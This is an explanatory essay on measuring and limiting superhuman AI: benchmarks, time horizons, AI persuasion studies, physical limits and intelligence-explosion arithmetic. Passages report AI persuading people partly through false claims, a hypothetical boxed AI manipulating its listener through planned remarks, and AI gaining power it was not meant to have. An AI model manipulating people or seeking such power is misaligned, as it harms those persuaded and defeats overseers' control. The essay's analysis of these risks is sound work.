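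Nobody can calculate the score, because proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without finishing, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine which will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness took up the idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

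The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program does. If a contrived language had a one-letter command for the whole game of chess, Deep Blue could get an excellent score. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

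A more basic difficulty in measuring a gap between machines and people is that Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would score. Much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses, which wouldn't help in most computable environments, and they wondered whether a person would do much better than some learning algorithms. The formula could therefore rank a machine far above us because of tasks that nobody cares about. Restricting it to tasks that matter to people would fix this, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

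### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' time, at which an AI is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the AI over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve falls to one half. It doesn't measure how long the AI itself takes, which may be a few minutes.

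In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An estimate at that level depends on the few longest tasks. If there were only five of them, success at one more would raise the AI's score on long tasks by 20 percentage points. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay experts to spend weeks or months on each one. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that he was worried METR would have more or less given up by 2027 for this reason.

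He also described two flaws in the method. The experts who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so an hour of human time doesn't mean the same thing throughout the scale. A model's horizon can also get shorter when the model improves at some tasks. For instance, improving only on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, which can move the halfway point towards shorter tasks. Kokotajlo doubted that either flaw makes a large difference.

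Better data wouldn't remove the limit at human level. If a system did better than people at software tasks of every length, it would, on the most natural reading, have an infinite time horizon, and so would any better system. Tasks that no person has completed can't be included, because they have no human completion time. The time horizon is therefore a good way to track a machine as it catches up with people, but it can't measure how far ahead the machine goes afterwards.

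### Combining tests, and running out of them

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests without using human times. It gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and chooses these numbers to match the scores that models actually get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The formula has the same shape as Elo's, with tests in place of opponents. Epoch AI can use it to compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

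On this index, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that Astra is a third more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The choice of scale also affects how progress looks. Since late 2024 the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, close to a straight line, while METR's horizons have grown exponentially, doubling every few months.

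The index also depends on having tests that the best models still fail. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems when the set appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the strongest models. In the formula, a perfect score makes C infinite, just as a 100–0 chess match makes a rating lead infinite. Any model beyond that point gets the same score, however easily it solves the problems.

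Mistakes in the test also matter more when scores are near the maximum. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the problems, a perfect solver scores 95%, and a model that scores 97% is probably benefiting from something other than ability. The corrected edition of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems, across all tiers.

Epoch AI's test uses unsolved Erdős problems, so it takes longer to saturate. Each problem an AI solves is evidence of a lead over human mathematicians, but the test can't measure the size of that lead because nobody knows how much longer people would have needed to solve the problem.

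### Persuasion

Researchers can compare persuaders by how much they change people's minds, even though persuasion has no right answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

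The best human persuaders could win £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies themselves and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
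| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a separate study, in which AI did slightly better than its average.)

The most persuasive individual moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 fewer than AI. We can apply a rough version of the AI Futures Project's rule by using points of opinion instead of standard deviations and treating the canvassers as typical professionals. The best human led the canvassers by 3.0 points, so a superintelligent persuader would have to lead the best human by twice that, 6.0 points. By this measure, AI was better than every person in the experiments but not superintelligent at persuasion. The required lead depends on who counts as typical, and would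 be more than four points higher if we used the random workers instead of the canvassers.

The scale also has a ceiling, because a person who already agrees completely can't agree more. AI's lead was 8.7 points with people initially fairly opposed to the proposal (the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points with people initially fairly favourable (the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues think this difference may partly reflect how little room the second group had to increase their agreement.

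The researchers also investigated where the lead came from. AI wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. When AI was limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the average number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

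The gap therefore seems to be in speed rather than in the quality of the arguments. The debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Letting them paste in their own prepared answers might help more. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text.

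The size of the gap depends on the task and on how long afterwards the effect is measured. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective. On opinions, it had been less than twice as effective as the canvassers. Among people contacted again five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

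These results apply to paid volunteers who exchanged text with strangers. Friends, doctors and politicians might do better against AI than the canvassers did, and speaking face to face would remove much of AI's advantage in speed.

### Is there one scale?

Some writers think the search for a general measure is a mistake because there is no single quantity to measure. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator excels at arithmetic, but neither ranks above us on a single scale of intelligence. Nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence.

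Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the argument more precise. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they argue that any weighting of those goals and environments is arbitrary. If one reasonable set of weights gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally reasonable set will give it a very different score.

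The weights can change who is ahead. Suppose a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 30 at interpreting everyday scenes, while a person scores 60 at both. With equal weights, both average 60. If mathematics counts twice as much as scenes, the machine leads 70 to 60. If scenes count twice as much as mathematics, it trails 50 to 60.

But weights can't reverse the order if one party is better at everything. If the machine scored 90 at mathematics and 70 at scenes, it would be ahead under any weights. A machine that surpassed people at every task would therefore be more capable than people, however many dimensions intelligence has, and Kelly is wrong to call the idea meaningless. He also predicts that no single machine will ever surpass people at everything, because designers always have to trade one ability against another. He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but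 no one machine beats an average person at everything physical. His prediction about engineering is reasonable but could turn out to be false. Even if it does, the size of the machine's lead will still vary from task to task.

A common defence of single scores is that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a statistic called *g*, for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter note that this is compatible with several kinds of ability, since a person can have a high *g* and also be unusually musical. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly accept the defence, writing that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. If two scores have a correlation of 0.9, one accounts for 81% of the variation in the other and a summary loses little, but at a correlation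 of 0.5 it accounts for only 25%.

The same reasoning supports Epoch AI's index, which can predict a model's score on a new test only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. This seems plausible for AI models, because companies train them on similar data and larger models usually do better in many subjects at once. The tests are also similar, since most involve text, code or mathematics. Adding tasks like pruning roses would probably weaken the correlations between scores.

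But a correlation among people, or among models, doesn't show how to compare a person with a model. A person who scores well on an IQ test can almost always interpret a cluttered room and count the chairs in it, so the test is a fair guide to abilities it doesn't measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that language models can get above-average IQ scores without having those other abilities. They call this pattern of great strengths and surprising weaknesses "strange intelligence". KataGo shows the same pattern within a single game, since it misses a trap that amateurs can see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that one absurd mistake doesn't prove a machine is unintelligent, just as being fooled by an optical illusion doesn't prove a person is.

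A single score is therefore more useful for comparing AI models with each other than for measuring the gap between a model and humans. A list of the gaps on each kind of task is more informative for comparing a model with humans.

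## Limits on what any intelligence could do

Some tasks would be impossible for any machine, however far ahead of people it was. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list limits that range from the speed of light to the time it takes to build things. These limits aren't equally firm. A new idea is unlikely to provide a way around the conservation of energy, but a better method can make a hard calculation easy, and money can pay for more laboratories. The limits also differ in how far they are above present human ability. People have already reached some of them, while others are more than thirty orders of magnitude away (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten).

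### Light, heat and matter

No signal can travel faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres a second. Communication on Earth reached this limit many decades ago, so its speed has almost no room for improvement, according to a comment on *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*. A radio signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the planet, even if a superintelligence sends it. The speed of travel could improve far more, because Voyager 1 moves at only about 1/18,000 of the speed of light.

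The speed of light also limits how a very large machine could think. Light travels 15 centimetres during one tick of a two-gigahertz processor, so parts of a computer that are further apart than that can't exchange signals within a tick. A signal would take at least 42 milliseconds, or about 85 million ticks, to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, so the parts would have to do most of their work separately.

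Energy sets another limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat, and experiments have since supported him:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The heat is unavoidable because erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, and the lost information has to pass into the surroundings.

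Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far today's chips are from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. If each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, so the limit is about three million times higher. Current kinds of chips could probably improve only about 200-fold, so most of the possible improvement would require a new technology.

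Engineers might get past Landauer's limit, because it applies only to erasure. A reversible computer, which could run every step backwards, wouldn't have to erase anything, though nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips. Cooling the chips is less promising, at least on Earth. To remove one joule of heat at 3 K and release it into a room at 300 K, even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work, which cancels all the energy saved by running the chips cold.

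In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most that one kilogram of matter could compute. A system with energy E can make at most 2E/πħ distinct changes a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. A large supercomputer does about 10^18 and weighs far more. Nobody expects to build Lloyd's computer, because it would have to turn all its mass into energy and would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. But no design could exceed this limit, including designs no human would think of.

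### Trying every combination

Suppose a company must say yes or no to each of *n* projects, and the projects affect each other so much that it can't judge them separately. Two projects give four combinations, ten give 1,024, and *n* give 2^n. A computer that tries every combination therefore takes twice as long for each extra project. If its owners get 10^10 times as much computing power, which is the growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues project for a decade, the number of extra projects it can handle in the same time is

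log2(10^10) ≈ 33

The table shows how many yes-or-no choices different computers could exhaust in a year if each combination took one step.

| Computer | Steps in a year | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| A large supercomputer | 3 × 10^25 | 84 |
| Ten billion of them | 3 × 10^35 | 117 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | 1.7 × 10^58 | 193 |

Even Lloyd's computer could handle only a little more than twice as many choices as a machine that exists today. A common kind of encryption key has 256 bits, and none of these computers could find one by trying every possible key, though someone could still steal it. If an ordinary computer at room temperature erased one bit for each key it tried, it would need about three trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its ten-billion-year life.

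Quantum computers don't remove the problem. The masthead above Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) says that they won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions in parallel. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that can search the combinations of n yes-or-no choices in about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n. No quantum method can do better if it learns only whether each guess is right. With Grover's method, ten billion times as much computing power lets a search handle 66 more choices instead of 33 more.

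Quantum computers can gain much more on problems with a special structure, such as factoring large numbers. In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that such structure is necessary for an exponential gain, at least if we measure speed by how often a computer must read its input. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, the team had checked the proof in Lean, but it had not yet been independently peer reviewed.

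### Why useful problems are usually easier

People rarely have to try every combination. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible trips has nearly 99,000 digits. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a trip 855,597 units long. By June researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528, so his was within 0.01 per cent of the best. In May 2004 they proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,597, so his was the shortest. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

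The researchers could do this because a single calculation can rule out a vast number of trips at once. For example, every trip must enter and leave each place, so no trip can be shorter than half the total found by adding up the two shortest links at every place. Real solvers use much stronger versions of this idea. A delivery company wouldn't need the proof, since it could have used Helsgaun's route 14 months earlier.

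Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI. Adding computing power to exhaustive search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and most progress has come from searching more cleverly. The figure of 33 extra choices is therefore a poor guide to what a better mind could do, because such a mind might find a method that makes most of the search unnecessary.

The best-studied example is 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether a set of switches can be arranged to satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition gives a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2^n steps, but for years researchers have had methods that take about 1.31^n. With ten billion times as much computing power, these methods could handle only about 85 more switches in the same time. Many researchers believed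 the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that every method for 3-SAT must take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed positive number *c*.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published papers claiming that the hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent in OpenAI's method as roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who co-writes the blog, had not checked the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis had fallen. In November, three specialists were still organising an independent examination.

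The new method probably has no immediate practical use. For a million switches, with logarithms to base 2, the formula gives about 2^(0.97n) steps if we ignore an unstated constant. The older methods are far faster, at about 2^(0.39n) steps. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the result doesn't directly break existing encryption. But the result shows that "intractable" can be a judgement about the methods we know, which a mind with better ideas may overturn.

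The same uncertainty affects the most famous question in the field, P versus NP. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer that quickly. Most experts think that some problems in NP are not in P. If they are right, every method for 3-SAT will be slow on some puzzles, whoever invents it. Their evidence is fairly weak. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) cites the many failed attempts to find a fast method, but adds that they aren't mathematical evidence. According to the post, a better reason is that a fast method for SAT, the general version of the puzzle, would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

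Some limits may now have been proved. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof about a calculation called the permanent. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can quickly calculate a similar quantity, the determinant, which is ad − bc, even for large tables. If the proofs are correct, no method built from addition and multiplication can do the same for the permanent.

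The proven minimum number of steps is still far below what the best known method needs. By the bound Aaronson gives for Anthropic's proof, a table with 1,000 rows would require at least on the order of a million steps, ignoring unstated constants, while the best known method takes about 2^1000. The result also doesn't settle P versus NP, because finding one good route doesn't require calculating a formula that covers every route.

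People may be much closer to the limit for multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers that modern AI relies on. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports OpenAI's claim that the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps for an *n*-by-*n* table. The textbook method takes n^3, so for a table with 10,000 rows the best method would need about 1,000 times fewer steps, again ignoring constants. If the proof is right, no later mind will find a method whose number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the table, though the constants may be too large for OpenAI's method to be useful.

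### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a simple case in which a ball bounces between three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between the discs are 5 centimetres wide.

Suppose the ball's path is wrong by a small distance, δ. The ball then hits a slightly different part of the disc, where the surface faces in a direction that differs by at least δ/R. The bounce doubles this difference, because the ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the error has grown to at least 2Lδ/R, or 5δ. After N bounces it is at least 5^N × δ. If Δ is the largest error we can accept, we can therefore predict at most this many bounces:

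N = log(Δ / δ) / log 5

An error of 2 centimetres can turn a direct hit on a disc into a miss. If we know the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre, we can predict about three bounces. If we know it to within the width of an atom (10^−10 metres), we can predict about twelve. A millionfold improvement in measurement adds fewer than nine bounces, however intelligent the person or machine predicting them.

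Heninger treats twelve bounces as the limit for any intelligence, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can prepare an object with both an exact position and an exact velocity. This limit seems too strict. A real pinball weighs about 80 grams, and the principle matters much less for heavy objects than for atoms. A rough calculation puts the limit from uncertainty at about 22 bounces. The atoms in the ball and discs probably limit prediction to fewer bounces than that, because they vibrate and make the surfaces uneven. Even the higher limit would help a predictor little, since gaining the ten extra bounces would require measurements ten million times finer.

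The same formula covers other chaotic systems if we replace 5 with the factor by which errors grow at each step. For the weather and other systems that change continuously, T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), where T is how far ahead we can predict and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, historical averages for a place forecast its weather better than simulations do. A superintelligence could improve on this, but not enough to forecast the weather on a particular afternoon next year. It could still predict averages, just as we can predict that July will be warmer than January in London.

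Nobody knows how far chaos limits predictions about people. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and that researchers haven't settled which is more typical of the whole brain. The question matters for one kind of story about godlike machines. In the story that AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes, a machine confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that the machine has planned but no human could understand. Such a plan would need accurate predictions at every link in the chain.

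The usual reply, made by a commenter on LessWrong's *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that a clever machine asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that doesn't depend on unpredictable things. Another commenter, on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, adds that control usually means avoiding situations in which only a genius could succeed. Heninger's own evidence supports them. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they score well without predicting the chaotic part of the game.

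People can also correct errors as they go. A pilot can't predict every gust of wind but lands safely by responding to each one. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence but argues that it would not stop one from outsmarting humanity. This seems right about chaos. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, AI moved average opinion without anyone having to predict what a particular brain would do.

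### Waiting for the outside world

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything scientists have written, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Simulations can help, but he points out that they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and someone has to check at real-world speed whether the omission matters.

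Kelly is right that thinking can't replace all experiments, but it can replace many. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, a task that often took months or years in the laboratory. It learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had measured over half a century. A better mind may therefore need fewer new experiments than we would, and may also learn more from existing ones. How many fewer depends on the field and can't be derived from the laws of physics.

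In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked when extra intelligence stops bringing returns, as another pilot does for an air force with no spare planes. He named five factors that could limit those returns: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans (such as laws and habits), and physical laws. He thought that intelligence would gradually get around most of these, but not physical laws, and predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. A tenfold acceleration would change the world, but it would be far smaller than the millionfold differences in computing speed that people often quote.

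### Intelligence and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished intelligence from power, which they defined as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, but people are far more powerful now because they have more knowledge and better tools. AI is another such tool. On this view, a highly intelligent machine that can't spend money, sign contracts or move anything has very little power, and people can decide how much power to give it.

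They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at two of the skills that lead to power. One was forecasting elections, because too much depends on chance, and the other was persuading people to act against their own interests. Later evidence counts somewhat against the second prediction. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers did. But this is a weak test, because participants could give at most £1 and many people see giving to charity as in line with their interests.

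A stronger reply is that an intelligent system can sometimes gain power that nobody meant to give it. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer take over more of it. The system drafted repairs, but the same knowledge would help an intruder. Intelligence and power are different, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but how easily a machine could use its intelligence to gain power depends on how secure the world around it is. That level of security will change over time, since AI can help defenders as well as attackers.

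Power also matters to the machines' development. Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that could slow the move from AGI to superintelligence and give possible answers to each.

| Obstacle | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data run out | Data from simulations and from the AI's own activity |
| Money, chips or energy can't keep up | Income from AI, and more efficient systems |
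| Today's neural networks prove inadequate | New designs, perhaps with help from AI |
| Research gets harder as a field matures | Many more artificial researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts | Learning by interaction, or larger groups of AI systems |
| People can't evaluate work better than their own | AI that helps with evaluation |
| Governments or companies slow AI down | Competition may weaken such efforts |

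These obstacles affect when a superintelligence might exist, and perhaps whether anyone will build one, but they don't determine what it could do afterwards. Genewein and colleagues leave open how serious each obstacle is, but they give some figures for the growing difficulty of research. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months, though they would still have to wait for their experiments.

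### How much room the limits leave

Any limit on intelligence could be well above human level. Forethought estimates how much effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits, ignoring human obstacles such as regulation.

| Source of growth | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 |
| Better chips | 10^6 |
| More chips, using solar power on Earth | 10^5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 10^14 |

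Multiplying the factors for software, chips and Earth-based power gives 10^23, and using all the Sun's energy instead gives 10^32.

The figure for software is the least certain. Forethought assumes that a person's brain does about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning and that training GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time, would take 10^29. If an operation in the brain is comparable to one in a computer, the brain learns 10^5 times more efficiently. Forethought then multiplies this by 10^4 to 10^10 because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The middle of the resulting range is 10^12. Forethought calls the essay a rough note, and an error of several orders of magnitude wouldn't be surprising.

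Even if effective compute could grow by a factor of only 10^15 instead of 10^23, there would be a great deal of room for growth, but exponential growth would use it up soon. At ten times a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10^23 in 23 years, though nobody could build power stations and chip factories on that scale so quickly unless robots did most of the work.

Capability also won't necessarily grow in proportion to computing power. With 10^23 times as much computing power, an exhaustive search could handle only 76 more yes-or-no choices, and the pinball forecast wouldn't extend by even one bounce unless someone measured the ball better. If the slow fall in error that Toby Ord described continues, the same increase would reduce a model's remaining error to about one-fourteenth of its present level. On problems where a new idea can replace most of the work, the gain could be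 enormous, but nobody can calculate it in advance.

### Forbidden, intractable, slow or merely unfamiliar

Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing. It helps to sort feats by what stands in the way. A feat is forbidden if it would break a law of physics or logic, and intractable if it would take more computation than anyone could ever do. It is slow if it is possible but needs a lot of building or experiment, and merely unfamiliar if someone with the right knowledge and equipment could do it without much difficulty.

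| Feat | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Get a reply from Alpha Centauri within a year | Forbidden | Light takes more than eight years for the round trip |
| Say of every possible program whether it will ever stop | Forbidden | Turing proved that no general method exists |
| Forecast the exact weather ten years ahead | Forbidden in practice | It would require impossibly precise measurements |
| Find a 256-bit key by trying them all | Intractable | There are about 10^77 keys |
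| Solve every large 3-SAT puzzle | Intractable, as far as anyone knows | All known methods are too slow on the hardest puzzles |
| Cure ageing | Slow, if possible | Someone has to find out whether treatments work |
| Enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere | Slow | It needs an enormous amount of material and energy |
| Read several books in a few seconds | Merely unfamiliar | Language models already do this |
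| Return after destruction | Merely unfamiliar for software | An operator restores a copy |

Whether a feat is possible can depend on the method. A chemical rocket can't reach a tenth of the speed of light, because the fuel would have to outweigh the rest of the rocket by a factor with nearly 2,900 digits. But no law of physics prevents a spacecraft from reaching that speed by other means, such as a light sail pushed by a powerful laser. We can therefore conclude that no machine could do something only if the reason applies to every method.

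"Slow" is the hardest class to quantify. One proposal for a Dyson sphere involves taking apart Mercury, which requires at least 1.8 × 10^30 joules to overcome the planet's gravity. At its present rate of energy use, humanity would need three billion years to supply that much, but the Sun gives it off in about 80 minutes. The time therefore depends mainly on how fast the builders can expand their power supply.

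Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) mentions a design by Damon Binder for a solar power system that an economy full of robots could double in weeks. Nobody has shown that the builders could double their power every four weeks and keep that up in space, but if they did, they could go from humanity's present supply to the Sun's whole output in about three and a half years. At 1% growth a year, that would take 3,100 years.

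Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies would be to build. It suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then estimating how long they would need. Nanotechnology that could build almost anything atom by atom is a good candidate, since many people forecast it confidently but few have planned it in detail. Analysts could get a useful answer without understanding a superintelligence, because if a billion AI systems as capable as top human experts could build the technology within a few years, a billion more capable ones could too.

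This kind of analysis has worked before. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space and that gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before a rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communications satellites about 19 years before it became feasible. Epoch AI concedes that it picked successful examples, but both men worked out what already known physics allowed.

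The opposite mistake is to call something physically impossible because no known method would work, as Clarke's imagined scientist of 1890 did with the two pieces of uranium.

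## How forecasts describe superintelligence

The limits on intelligence allow a very large gap between people and machines, but they don't show how quickly such a gap could open, or whether it ever will. Most forecasts of rapid change depend on the idea that an AI system good enough at AI research can help build a better system, which can then help build an even better one.

### Good and Vinge

In 1965, Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

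In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research needs something that the machines can't supply. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

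Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in a 1993 essay about the "singularity", a point beyond which people could no longer predict the future. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also doubted that speed alone would be enough, and asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years.

### How AI could speed up AI research

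AI researchers think of ideas, write code to test them, run experiments on large computers and decide what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's AI systems took over some of this work. At first people wrote all the code. From 2023 they copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files.

The AI Futures Project has built a mathematical model of how AI might develop. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. After that, automating the coding helps less and less, because the company lacks the computing power to run all the experiments its AI could program.

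The company can still get more out of each experiment if its AI has better "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. So whether progress keeps getting faster depends mainly on whether research taste improves quickly enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

### The arithmetic of ten doublings

Suppose AI research takes a year to double in speed, and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. The number of years that *n* doublings take is then

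1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−1) = (1 − b^n) / (1 − b)

If *b* is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year and the total is simply *n*.

| Research speed | Years if b = 0.7 | Years if b = 1 | Years if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the original | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 8 times | 2.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 32 times | 2.8 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 1,024 times (ten doublings) | 3.2 | 10 | 26.0 |

With *b* at 0.7, the tenth doubling takes only 15 days. All the doublings together take no more than three years and four months, so in theory research would become infinitely fast by then. With *b* at 1.2, the tenth doubling takes more than five years.

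Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time. According to Genewein and colleagues, Ray Solomonoff first discussed it in connection with self-improving AI in 1985. They add that growth in real, finite systems usually slows long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when growth in AI research would slow.

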